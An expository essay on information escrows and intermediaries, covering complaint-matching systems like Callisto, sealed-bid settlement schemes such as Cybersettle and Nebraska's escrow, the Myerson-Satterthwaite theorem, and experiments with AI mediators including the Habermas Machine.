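A crush list matches two people who want each other, while an allegation escrow matches people who have complaints about the same person. In Ayres and Unkovic's simulated university, Maya and then Lena deposit complaints against the same professor, and once Lena deposits hers, the escrow sends both complaints to the authorities. A more cautious design could wait for three complaints before sending any.

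Neither woman knows whether she is the first to complain. If both describe the same behaviour, Lena's account is more credible because she can't be copying a public accusation. This safeguard fails if the two have secretly agreed on a story. Complaint matching is therefore riskier than a crush list, since a match affects someone who never took part.

Callisto, an American non-profit, built such a system for colleges. Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* explains that in the original version, students could hold back a report until another student named the same perpetrator, and the system then sent both reports to the college. In 2019 Callisto ended its partnerships with colleges and began offering its services directly to survivors. Since October 2023, anyone with an American college email address has been able to use the current version, Callisto Vault.

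A survivor who wants a match enters the state where the assault happened, her contact details and an identifier for the perpetrator, such as a phone number or social media handle. If someone else enters the same identifier, the system passes both entries to a counsellor. According to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger's (2026) article on Callisto's design, the counsellor contacts each survivor separately and explains her options, and the two meet only if both agree. Callisto tells college administrators that using the Vault sends no report to any authority, so a survivor who wants to make a complaint must file it herself.

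The counsellor also guards against fishing. According to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger, assailants often enter their own social media identifiers, presumably to find out whether anyone has named them. Fishing on a crush list causes embarrassment at worst, but in complaint matching an automatic introduction could identify a victim to her attacker. The counsellor therefore checks each account before doing anything else.

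### How many complaints find a match

In its 2017–18 report, Callisto said that 15% of the records entered for matching that year had been matched, as had 10% of all records since the launch, so most stayed locked. For the following year, the New York Health Foundation, which funded the project, reported 3,528 website visitors and 280 records, with 87 "submitted into a match". That phrase could mean that the 87 had been matched or that they were waiting for a match. Survivors reported more than 30 of the cases to college officials.

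Low use alone could explain match rates like these. Suppose every assailant has six victims, close to the average for repeat assailants in a 2002 study that Arrieta and Crivellini Eger cite. If each victim makes a deposit with probability *u*, a given deposit finds a match with probability

1 − (1 − *u*)⁵

The calculated match rate is 14% if 3% of victims use the system, 41% if 10% do and 83% if 30% do. Real match rates would be lower at each level of use, because some assailants have only one victim and two survivors may know the same man by different identifiers.

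Unmatched deposits do harm only if they replace open complaints, as some did in Ayres and Unkovic's simulation. To address this, Ayres and Unkovic argue that depositors should keep the right to complain on their own at any time, and that the escrow should make it easy to turn a deposit into an ordinary complaint. According to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger, about 20% of student cases reach the police, so there may be few open complaints to divert. Still, a survivor who has made a deposit may feel that she has done her part and wait for a match instead of complaining openly.

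Callisto's best-known statistic is that survivors who visited its campus website were six times more likely to report an assault than those who did not. This does not establish that the system increases reporting, because people who are already considering a report are more likely to visit such a site. Callisto's later account of its history applies the same figure to survivors who "used" the platform, which makes it sound more like an effect of the system. A better test would introduce the system at randomly chosen colleges and compare the total number of formal complaints there with the total at the other colleges.

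Fewer figures are available for the current version. Callisto's *Our Impact* reports accounts in 49 states and some matches of three or more survivors, but doesn't give the total number of matches. It also says that 75% of users reported better emotional well-being after using the platform. Writing down what happened may help a survivor even without a match, but the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from Callisto.

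### AI matchmakers

Several companies now offer or promise an AI system that chooses partners for users, so that they don't have to browse endless profiles. The app Known replaces swiping with a voice interview of about 30 minutes, according to *AI Dating App* (Song, 2026). Overtone, from Hinge's founder Justin McLeod, promises to drop the usual features of dating apps, but *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (Fullerton, 2026) calls the plan vague. Neither report gives measured results.

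The South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) follows Marie Lansley of San Francisco, a customer of the dating service Known. She talked to its AI voice for about 15 minutes, and weeks later received a match with a written explanation of why the two might suit each other. He wasn't her type, and she was reluctant to pay the $15 fee to meet him. The fee gives Known a reason to favour meetings, whether or not they go well. But agreeing to pay it also shows more interest than adding someone to a crush list for free.

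An AI matchmaker of this sort mainly makes searching easier. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Chatbots Hit The Dating Scene, Becoming The Lovelorn's Modern-day Cyrano* (2026) reports that, for now, people who use AI for dating most often ask a chatbot to draft messages or interpret the ones they receive.

A more ambitious approach lets two AI agents talk before their users do. Shang, Yan and Liu (2025), in *Love First, Know Later*, had a language model play both people on a simulated date, then rate how well they got on. They tested the ratings against real speed-dating records. One measure was how often a method ranked a couple who matched above a couple who didn't, where guessing scores 0.50. Using only information from before the date, the simulation scored 0.60 and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.61. On a set of divorce data, the simulation scored 0.92 and logistic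 regression scored 1.00.

Shang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the predictions become accurate as the simulated people's behavior approaches that of the real people. A stronger model may imitate them more closely, but it can't recover what a short profile leaves out.

Users may not want to talk to somebody else's agent. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) analyses a survey of 2,617 users of the dating platform Fledge.Love, most of whom answered in Russian. Respondents saw mock-ups of an agent that would message matches for them. About 41% were keener to send their own agent than to answer another person's, and only 2% were keener to answer than to send.

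Leshchikova and colleagues estimate from the answers that 38% would want to send an agent and 12% would willingly chat with one. If users paired up at random, both conditions would hold in only about 4% of cases, or 13% if each "might" counts as half a yes. Letting people send an agent only if they would accept one would exclude about two-thirds of those who want to send one.

The survey also asked about two agents chatting to find common interests before their users join in. Respondents liked this idea better than answering someone else's agent themselves, perhaps because neither person has to talk to a machine. In the study's model, a user of average openness has about a 77% chance of finding the agents' chat at least funny enough to watch, but only about a 4% chance of calling it a "super idea". The same user has a 29% chance of being even possibly willing to answer someone else's agent.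 Respondents were reacting to pictures of a product, and amusement is a weak guide to what people would do with a real one.

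## Sealed offers that stay secret unless they cross: blind bidding in bargaining and lawsuits

A crush list only has to detect whether two people both said yes. A buyer and a seller also have to agree on a price, and each would rather hear the other's figure first. A buyer who opens at $100 shows that she would pay at least that much, and a seller who would have taken $80 now knows to ask for more. So both may open with figures they don't mean, and some of these negotiations end without a deal even though one would have suited both.

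Blind bidding is an information escrow for prices. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analysed a version in which the buyer and the seller each give a sealed offer to a third party. If the buyer's offer is higher, they trade at the midpoint, so if the buyer offers 100 and the seller asks 80, the price is 90. If the buyer's offer is lower, there is no deal, and neither ever sees the other's figure.

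### Why people shade their bids

Secrecy removes one reason for caution, but both parties still have another, because their offers affect the price. A party's reservation price is the worst price they would accept. If a buyer bids her reservation price of 100 and the seller asks 80, she pays the midpoint, 90. If she bids 84 instead, she pays 82. As long as the offers still cross, the buyer gains by bidding low and the seller gains by asking high.

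The standard example shows how far this goes. The object is worth *v* to the buyer and *c* to the seller. Each knows only their own value, and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the buyer considers raising her bid *b* slightly. On every deal she would have made anyway, she now pays half of the increase. In return she makes a few extra deals, each worth *v* − *b* to her. The seller's lowest ask turns out to be 1/4, so her chance of already having a deal is proportional to *b* − 1/4. At her best bid the gain and the cost balance:

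*v* − *b* = ½(*b* − ¼), so *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12

By the same reasoning, the seller's best ask is 2*c*/3 + 1/4. The offers cross when

2*v*/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2*c*/3 + 1/4, or *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4

A buyer who values the item at 0.8 bids about 0.62, a seller who values it at 0.2 asks about 0.38, and they trade at 0.5. But a buyer who values it at 0.6 bids 0.48 and a seller who values it at 0.4 asks 0.52, so they miss a deal that would have gained them 0.2 in total.

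Bidders who behave this way miss about 44% of the worthwhile deals. They still get about 84% of the possible gains, because every deal they miss is worth less than 1/4.

*Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) describes an experiment with sealed offers and a bonus for reaching a settlement. When the bonus was large enough, each bidder's best strategy was to bid their true value, whatever the other did. Many still shaded their bids away from it.

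### A limit on every intermediary

It is natural to look for a better rule than splitting the difference. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rule can be perfect. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller of a single object, under these conditions:

- Each knows their own value for the object but only the likely range of the other's.
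- The two values are independent, any value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so either party might value the object more.
- Both care only about their average gain, and either can refuse to take part if they expect to lose.
- Nobody outside the deal puts in money.

Under these conditions, no procedure can make self-interested people trade in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

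The theorem applies to haggling, auctions, human brokers and software because of an argument called the revelation principle. For any bargaining procedure, a broker could ask both parties in confidence how much they value the item, work out what each would have done in that procedure, and do it for them. If the buyer could gain by lying to this broker, she could also have gained by acting differently in the original procedure. So every procedure has an equivalent in which both parties tell a broker the truth, and Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to show that no such broker can arrange every worthwhile trade.

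The obstacle is the subsidy needed to keep both sides honest. Suppose a broker charges the buyer the seller's value and pays the seller the buyer's value. Neither can improve their own price by lying, so both tell the truth. But if the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.2, the buyer pays 0.2 and the seller receives 0.8, so someone else must supply the other 0.6. In the standard example, the subsidy averages 1/6, as much as the average value of the trades, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would work. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* gives the general reason, which is that each side needs a reward in keeping with its private information.

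Without a subsidy, any procedure has to give up some worthwhile trades. In the standard example, where values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the trades that happen must be worth at least 1/2 on average, whatever the rules. The average worthwhile trade is worth only 1/3, so some of the less valuable ones must be given up. No rule achieves higher total gains in this example than splitting the difference.

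They also consider a broker who wants to make a profit. Their formulas imply that in the standard example, such a broker arranges a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. The table compares this broker with the other procedures and with a fixed price of 0.5 that either party can accept or reject.

| Procedure | When they trade | Worthwhile deals made | Possible gains realised |
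|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 0.5 | *v* ≥ 0.5 and *c* ≤ 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| Splitting the difference | *v* − *c* ≥ 0.25 | 56% | 84% |
| Profit-seeking broker | *v* − *c* ≥ 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
| Honest reports with an outside subsidy | *v* > *c* | 100% | 100% |

The profit-seeking broker keeps half of the gains realised, which leaves the buyer and seller with a quarter of what was possible. They would do much better with the fixed price, which needs only someone to name it. A go-between's self-interest can therefore cost the parties far more than an imperfect rule.

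An intermediary can't get around the theorem by asking better questions, because people still gain by misleading the intermediary. It has to change one of the theorem's conditions. It might learn people's values from another source, such as their past purchases. Or it might sign people up before they know their own values and hold them to the result, which removes their freedom to walk away.

Some situations also fall outside the theorem. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller who values an object at either 1 or 4 and a buyer who values it at either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. They also assume that the object's value to a person doesn't depend on how much money they have. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* drops this assumption and gives natural examples in which perfect trade is possible.

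### Hiding a weak case

In a sale, naming a figure mainly risks a worse price. In a lawsuit, a reasonable figure can also suggest a weak case, and Gertner and Miller designed their settlement escrow to reduce this problem. The plaintiff and defendant could each submit a figure to the court clerk, and if the figures crossed, the case would settle at the midpoint. Otherwise the clerk would reveal nothing, not even whether the other side had made an offer.

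Keeping offers secret unless they cross can protect a plaintiff from revealing that her claim is weak. Suppose a defendant thinks a claim is equally likely to be weak, worth $20,000 in court, or strong, worth $60,000. Only the plaintiff knows which. A trial would cost each side another $5,000. A plaintiff with a weak claim would gladly settle for $20,000. But if she asks for that openly, the defendant realises the claim is weak and offers $15,000, which is all she would have left after a trial. If she demands a large sum instead, he may think her claim is strong.

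With an escrow, a plaintiff with a weak claim can deposit a demand for $20,000. If the defendant has offered $24,000, they settle at $22,000, and he learns that her claim was weak only when it is too late to use the information. If he has offered only $10,000, he hears nothing, and he can't infer anything about her claim because no plaintiff would have accepted so little.

A defendant who has offered $24,000 does learn something from the silence. If every plaintiff with a weak claim made a deposit, he could be sure that this claim was strong. If only half of them did, the chance of a strong claim would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. A plaintiff with a weak claim can therefore still gain by staying out of the escrow and passing for someone with a strong one. Gertner and Miller accept that their escrow reduces this problem without removing it. It helps because defendants who make unserious offers learn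 nothing, whereas they would have taken advantage of an open concession.

Their formal model starts with ordinary bargaining, in which the plaintiff makes a demand, the defendant can make a counteroffer, and the case goes to trial if both fail. When they add an escrow at the beginning, more cases settle, and they settle earlier and typically for amounts closer to the true damages. Chatterjee and Samuelson's procedure gives the parties a single chance to trade, whereas the escrow lets them continue bargaining afterwards, which is more realistic because it is hard to keep lawyers from negotiating.

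Gertner and Miller think secrecy matters more in lawsuits than in most negotiations, because both sides are bargaining over the same uncertain sum. Evidence that a claim is weak lowers what the plaintiff can expect to win and what the defendant can expect to pay. In a pay negotiation, by contrast, a worker who reveals that her alternative job is poor doesn't change what her work is worth to the employer. They note that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't strictly apply to lawsuits, because it assumes that neither party's information affects how much the other values what is being traded.

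An escrow could also avoid some problems with open offers. An open offer often becomes the starting point for further haggling, and people tend to think less of a concession because an opponent made it. A defendant who offers a reasonable sum also shows the plaintiff that her case is worth pursuing, and so can no longer hope that she will drop it. But an escrow does little for a plaintiff who wants her case heard in court, or for a company that fights every claim to discourage future ones. It might also attract some lawsuits from people who only want a settlement offer, although Gertner and Miller expect few of these.

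### What happened in the laboratory

Babcock and Landeo (2004), in *Settlement escrows*, tested the idea by having Carnegie Mellon University students bargain under rules based on Gertner and Miller's model, some with an escrow and some without. When one side knew more than the other about the claim, significantly more pairs settled with an escrow. The outcomes were also a larger percentage of the true damage, so the extra settlements did not come from plaintiffs accepting low offers.

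This is good evidence that an escrow can help two people who have both been given access to one. It is weaker evidence that an escrow would help people who have to seek one out, or help in disputes where the difficulty isn't secrecy. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) reviews experiments on one such difficulty, self-serving bias. People who read the same evidence tend to think it favours their own side.

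In one of these experiments, students played a motorcyclist suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both sides read the same testimony, police reports and maps, and knew that a real judge had already set an award. They had six five-minute rounds to settle. They could talk face to face, and each round ended with both sides submitting a figure at the same time. If the figures crossed, the case settled at the midpoint. Each failed round added $5,000 in legal costs. If all six failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

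Some students learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, and others only afterwards. Those who knew beforehand settled less often and took longer. In a similar experiment with 160 students, plaintiffs predicted an average award of $38,953 and defendants $24,426.

Keeping offers secret can't close a gap of this kind. Even if both sides submitted their true reservation prices, offers based on those averages would cross only if a trial cost the two sides more than about $14,500 combined. Blind bidding suits disputes in which both sides privately value the case at about the same amount but don't want to be the first to say so.

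### Cybersettle

Government Technology's *Virtual Arbitration* describes how Charlie Brofman, an American trial lawyer, faced this situation in 1995. The other side was demanding $1 million in an insurance case. Both lawyers knew the case was worth far less, but neither would name a realistic figure. They finally wrote down their bottom lines and handed them to a court clerk, who was to give a thumbs-up if the figures were within a few thousand dollars of each other. They were within $1,000, and the lawyers split the difference.

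Brofman co-founded Cybersettle to do the same thing online. Its software compares a defendant's offers with a claimant's demands and settles the case near the midpoint if they cross. According to Ayres and Unkovic, the company reported on its website in 2011 that it had facilitated over $1.8 billion in claims from more than 250,000 cases. That averages about $7,200 per case, so most were probably routine injury and insurance claims.

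New York City began a trial of the system in February 2004. Claims Journal (2004) reported that the city comptroller hoped it would save money at a time of billion-dollar deficits. The city receives about 24,000 legal claims a year, many from people who tripped on a pavement or had an accident on city property. Michael Aaronson, who ran the bureau that handles them, told Government Technology that the city had been reluctant to reveal its top figure before a lawsuit, because if the claimant then sued, that figure would become the starting point for a higher demand. With blind bidding, he said, "we can give our best number without fear".

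This is almost exactly the problem Gertner and Miller had described. In the first 90 days, the city settled about 200 claims through Cybersettle for an average of a little over $11,000, compared with about $27,500 for claims of the same type that went to litigation. Aaronson counted the difference of about $16,000 per claim as a saving.

Some of that difference would exist without Cybersettle. People with serious injuries or strong evidence have more reason to hold out for a trial, so the claims that settle early are probably worth less to begin with. If the claims were alike, much of the city's saving was money that claimants would otherwise have received, although they also avoided legal fees and years of waiting. Comparing payments doesn't show whether the two sides gained jointly, which depends on how much both saved in costs and how many of the cases would have settled anyway.

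Cybersettle's rules also depart from an even split. Ayres and Unkovic describe a cap on settlements at 20% above the claimant's demand. If a defendant offers $100,000 and the claimant asks for only $5,000, the claimant receives $6,000 rather than the midpoint of $52,500. The cap applies whenever the offer is more than 40% above the demand, and it always favours the defendant. It protects defendants who badly overestimate a claim, which may make insurers more willing to submit their best figure. But it also gives claimants less reason to submit a modest demand, and higher demands are less likely to cross.

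### Nebraska

Nebraska tried something closer to Gertner and Miller's original proposal. In 2001 the state required that people in district court lawsuits purely about money be able to use a settlement escrow run by the state's Office of Dispute Resolution. The office's director told Ayres and Unkovic that litigants deposited 252 offers and one case settled. The state ended the programme in 2004, and the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1* (2009) repealed the law as obsolete.

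Most of the offers apparently failed because the other side never made one. Low use could explain this, as it could for complaint matching. If one litigant in twenty deposited an offer, independently of what the other side did, only about 13 of the 252 offers would have a counterpart. Those 13 would come from six or seven cases, which would settle only if the offers crossed, so a single settlement would not be surprising.

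Strict secrecy probably made this worse, because nobody could tell the other side that an offer was waiting. A plaintiff's lawyer in Nebraska had no particular reason to think the defendant had made a deposit, so filling in the form could easily seem like a waste of time.

Cybersettle had large customers that could make many offers. New York City was building a link that would let its staff load a claim into the system with one click. A claimant's lawyer dealing with the city could reasonably expect an offer in return, and a lawyer with many such clients would soon learn the routine. The system also allowed three bids in each round and unlimited rounds. Aaronson said that the city often went into extra rounds if it was still getting a response. Each side could therefore tell that the other was still interested without seeing its bids.

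The kind of dispute may also have mattered. Aaronson said that both sides in New York's claims knew roughly what the claims were worth, which makes offers likely to cross once people submit them. Nebraska's litigants had already gone to court, and some may have done so because they disagreed about the value of the claim. A secret offer does little to resolve that disagreement.

Babcock and Landeo's experiment with students showed that an escrow can produce more settlements when both sides are ready to use it. Nebraska's failure doesn't contradict that result, because it concerns an earlier stage and shows that offering an escrow doesn't make people ready to use it. Cybersettle's totals show that a commercial service can get many people to use one, but not how many extra settlements resulted, since most lawsuits settle before trial anyway. Aaronson did say that the system had greatly increased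 the city's number of early settlements compared with its previous programmes. A court or insurer could measure the effect properly by inviting both sides in randomly chosen cases to bid, then comparing how often and how soon all the invited and uninvited cases settled.

### A neutral person who makes suggestions

In conciliation, a neutral third party openly proposes a compromise that the parties are free to ignore. Unlike the clerk in a settlement escrow, a conciliator keeps no secrets between the parties, so each side can see anything the other says or accepts.

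A recent laboratory experiment in France tested whether such suggestions prevent impasses. Two participants, the litigants, had 60 seconds to divide a loss of €10 between them by sending proposals back and forth. If they failed, a computer imposed a division it had drawn at random, and each paid another €1. This division represented a court judgment. Each litigant had a 50% chance of seeing it in advance, without knowing whether the other had seen it.

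In some sessions, a third participant acted as conciliator. The conciliator always knew the judgment, could send suggestions to both litigants, and earned a fixed €15. The conciliators' opening suggestions tended to lie between an equal split and the judgment, which gave the litigants a hint of the judgment they would face if they failed to agree.

About 29% of the 1,670 negotiations ended without agreement. Conciliation made no significant difference to this rate or to the average division of the loss. The researchers planned for enough participants to detect a change of about 15 percentage points, so they could have missed a small benefit, but the effects they estimated were close to zero.

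Conciliation did help people reach agreement in less time and with fewer proposals. It also led to more equal divisions when both litigants were selfish, judging by their choices in a separate task. In a real dispute, where each month of delay adds legal fees, faster agreement could be valuable even if no more cases settled. But the litigants had only a minute to bargain, which left little time to explain themselves, and the conciliator could suggest only numbers. A mediator who can listen to both sides, keep confidences and reword what they say has more ways to help.

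## AI as a mediator in disputes and political disagreement

Unlike the conciliators in the French experiment, most human mediators can calm people down and ask what each side cares about most. Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2025), in *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration*, define mediation as a process in which a neutral third party helps people reach a voluntary agreement without imposing a decision. Mediation takes a lot of time and effort. Language models can read and answer messages in seconds, and researchers have tested them as mediators in quarrels between two people and in political disagreements within groups.

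### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 Americans play an online seller in a heated dispute. A buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believed the wrong one had arrived and wanted a refund. The seller thought the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. They had to settle how much of the price to refund, whether to remove each review, and who should apologise.

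An AI mediator followed 55 of the disputes, a human mediator followed 50, and the other 59 had no mediator. The human mediators were untrained people recruited online. They and the AI had the same instructions, which were to let the parties settle the dispute themselves if possible and to step in if the parties became hostile, got stuck, misunderstood each other, made unreasonable demands or asked for help.

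The AI mediator consisted of two language models. After each message, the smaller and faster one, GPT-5 mini, rated from one to ten how much the dispute needed a mediator. If the score was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message to both sides. This kept waiting times short.

Both kinds of mediator could also see each side's priorities. Before the dispute, every seller divided 100 points among the four issues, and could later earn a bonus for getting what they had rated highly. GPT-4o, another language model, always played the buyer, with the same division of points each time. The last column of the table shows an invented seller who cares mostly about the buyer's review.

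| Issue | Buyer | Average seller | Invented seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 39 | 20 |
| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 | 30 | 60 |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Receiving an apology | 13 | 15 | 10 |

Suppose the invented seller gives a full refund and the buyer removes the bad review. The buyer gains 57 points and the seller 60. If the seller keeps the money and the review stays up, the buyer gets 14 and the seller 20. Two people arguing about who misread a listing could easily overlook this trade, but a mediator who can see both sides' points could find it quickly.

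Hale and Gratch measure the room for such trades by comparing the buyer's list of points, *b*, with the seller's, *s*:

integrative potential = 1 − (*b* · *s*) / (|*b*| |*s*|)

The result is 0 when both sides have the same priorities and approaches 1 as their priorities diverge. It is about 0.08 for the average seller's points and 0.44 for the invented seller's.

### Calmer sellers, but no clear rise in settlements

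The parties failed to agree in 47.3% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 54.2% of those with no mediator and 58.0% of those with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance (*p* = .53). Each group had so few disputes that the results are compatible with the AI mediator leading to anything from 25 fewer impasses per 100 disputes than no mediator to 11 more.

The evidence that the AI calmed people down is stronger. Another language model scored the emotions in the sellers' messages. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion averaged 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages and 0.18 just after. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after the human mediators' messages. In the disputes without a mediator, Hale and Gratch looked at the moments when GPT-5 mini would have called for a message and found no significant fall either. So the sellers were probably not just cooling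 off by themselves.

The emotion scores are rough, however. They combine anger, fear and sadness, and when people rated a sample of the messages, their ratings correlated moderately with the model's for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). For anger alone, the difference among the three conditions was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .07).

The AI also suggested trade-offs more often than the human mediators did, at 38% of its opportunities to speak compared with 7% of theirs, although the humans sent nearly as many messages. In one case, the AI proposed either a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for shipping, or a partial refund with both sides updating their reviews. One human mediator told the parties only that both would have to compromise.

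These suggestions may have helped the parties find better deals. Joint gains in AI-mediated disputes improved relative to those in human-mediated disputes as the room for trade-offs increased, but this result was only marginally significant (*p* = .056). Hale and Gratch counted every impasse as zero points, so higher joint gains could reflect better deals, more frequent deals, or both. They also left unmediated disputes out of this analysis, so it can't show whether the AI did better than no mediator.

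These findings may not fully apply to disputes between two people, because the buyer was always an AI. More than half of the unmediated disputes failed, compared with about a fifth in an earlier study where people played both roles. Trained mediators might also have done better than the novices. The sellers learned only afterwards that they had been dealing with an AI, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a mediator they know is an AI.

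A real mediator would also have to discover the parties' priorities. A party who expects the mediator to look for trades has a reason to exaggerate how much a concession would hurt, much as a bidder in a sealed-bid auction may offer less than the item is worth to them.

Hale and Gratch built on earlier studies in which a language model advised or commented but did not mediate live. In one, Hale and colleagues had a model read finished disputes and mark where it would have intervened. It chose to intervene more often in disputes that had ended in impasse, and outside raters preferred its messages to those of novice human mediators. In a second study, human mediators got better outcomes when they acted more like the model suggested. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) tested several models on online flame wars, partly with simulated users, and found "promising yet uneven" abilities, with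 GPT and Claude models doing better than open-source ones.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator for political disagreement is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system writes a statement that a divided group can endorse. The group might be five people discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16.

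1. Each person spends five minutes privately writing down an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from the five opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system counts these predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election, under a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
4. The five people rank the statements that the system returns, and each writes a private criticism of the winner.
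5. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group votes again.

This takes about 15 minutes, and the five people never talk to each other. Mediators call it a caucus when they meet each party separately like this. It spares people from defending an unpopular view in front of the others. In a follow-up article, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest this may make people more open about what they really think.

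The original experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Most came from an online recruitment platform, but 200 were chosen to represent the population by age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to mediate. These mediators received some training and a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

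This comparison used only the first round, without criticisms. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. They might have liked it just because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the machine ignored some of the criticisms. Participants ranked the statements higher when the machine had used their criticisms.

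### Did it leave people less divided?

Tessler and colleagues also asked participants for their views before and after the discussions. They measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

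Agreement did not rise in 75 other groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, so the group statement seems to have mattered. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in groups that had preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's. This suggests that the benefit comes from a good statement written after private consultation, and that the machine's main advantages are speed and cost.

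The 200 representative participants discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. They also came to agree more, and on five questions there was some evidence that the groups' views moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

The 2026 follow-up reports only this replication, which came from the same team. The groups also had no more than five members. For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues propose forming 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each, and then combining the groups' statements in stages. Residents could check the statement at each stage. But the follow-up warns that seeking endorsement from a large group might produce short, bland statements.

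### Who writes the instructions

Whoever designs an AI mediator sets its rules. The Habermas Machine's designers wrote sample questions, had a language model generate more, and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that this let a company and its software set the political agenda. For example, the samples included a question about horoscopes but could have included one about regulating big technology companies. He accepts that the machine could work just as well with questions that participants choose.

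His deeper objection is that the machine is designed to produce agreement. A group might learn more from discovering that its members' positions can't be reconciled, but the designers would count that as a failure. The members also have no chance to question each other's reasons, though many theorists consider such questioning the point of deliberation. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), Volpe also questions what kind of agreement an AI consensus generator would produce.

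Habermas himself also objected. *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a blog post about an article in the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, reports that he had not approved the use of his name and thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use his name for any future project.

Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean consensus. A statement can record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which gives the group an agenda for its next discussion. They describe the statements as proposals that people can criticise or reject. This partly answers the objection, because nobody has to accept the result. But a system that picks the statements it predicts people will endorse can still pick a vague one that they endorse because it hides their disagreement.

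### Whether a suggestion can be neutral

Mediators disagree about how much to suggest. A facilitative mediator helps the parties talk, while an evaluative mediator also proposes solutions. Hale and Gratch place their AI closer to the evaluative style. The parties can refuse a proposal, but the mediator's choice of what to propose can determine who gains more.

In the jersey dispute, if both sides remove their reviews and nobody apologises, a full refund gives the buyer 73 points and the average seller 30, a total of 103. A partial refund gives the buyer 44.5 and the seller 49.5, a total of 94. A mediator who wants the largest joint gain would propose the full refund, and one who wants a more even split would propose the partial one. Adding the two sides' points assumes that a point is worth as much to the buyer as to the seller.

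Offering both options, as the AI did in some of its messages, would leave the choice to the parties. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland recommend this as a safeguard in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), because a single recommendation can anchor people's expectations. They also prefer that AI find agreement among people's own statements rather than write a consensus statement for them. Finding existing agreement gives the system less power over the wording, but it may miss a compromise that nobody has proposed.

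The human mediators in the jersey disputes also had a stake in a settlement. Hale and Gratch paid them a bonus only if the parties agreed, ranging from $1.50 to $3.00 depending on how much of the possible joint gain the parties reached. The developer of an AI mediator may have interests of its own. Palomo Hernández argues that Google benefits from the Habermas Machine because a socially useful AI makes the public less worried about the technology and less inclined to demand regulation.

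### Majorities and minorities

A group statement can neglect the minority even when everyone's vote counts equally. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used software to convert each opinion and group statement into numbers representing its meaning, then placed each on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". From this, they estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in each statement.

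Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinion is at +1 and the minority's at −1, this change moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, closer to the middle but still on the majority's side.

People's own views tended to move towards the majority, which grew in about 30% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20–26%. So a minority can have more than its share of influence on the text while losing supporters. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people moved towards the majority simply because they had seen more statements on its side.

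Whether 0.36 is fair depends on the purpose of the statement. Extra weight may be reasonable if the aim is a text that everyone can accept, but a report of public opinion should probably stay close to 0.29. The designers can adjust the balance by changing how the system counts the predicted votes, which makes the rule easier to inspect, though someone still has to choose it.

Giving critics extra weight might also tempt people to exaggerate. The machine is designed for people who state their views sincerely, and the 2026 follow-up warns that some may learn to manipulate the result. Participants in the experiments had little at stake politically, so the results are a poor guide to how a party or lobby group would behave.

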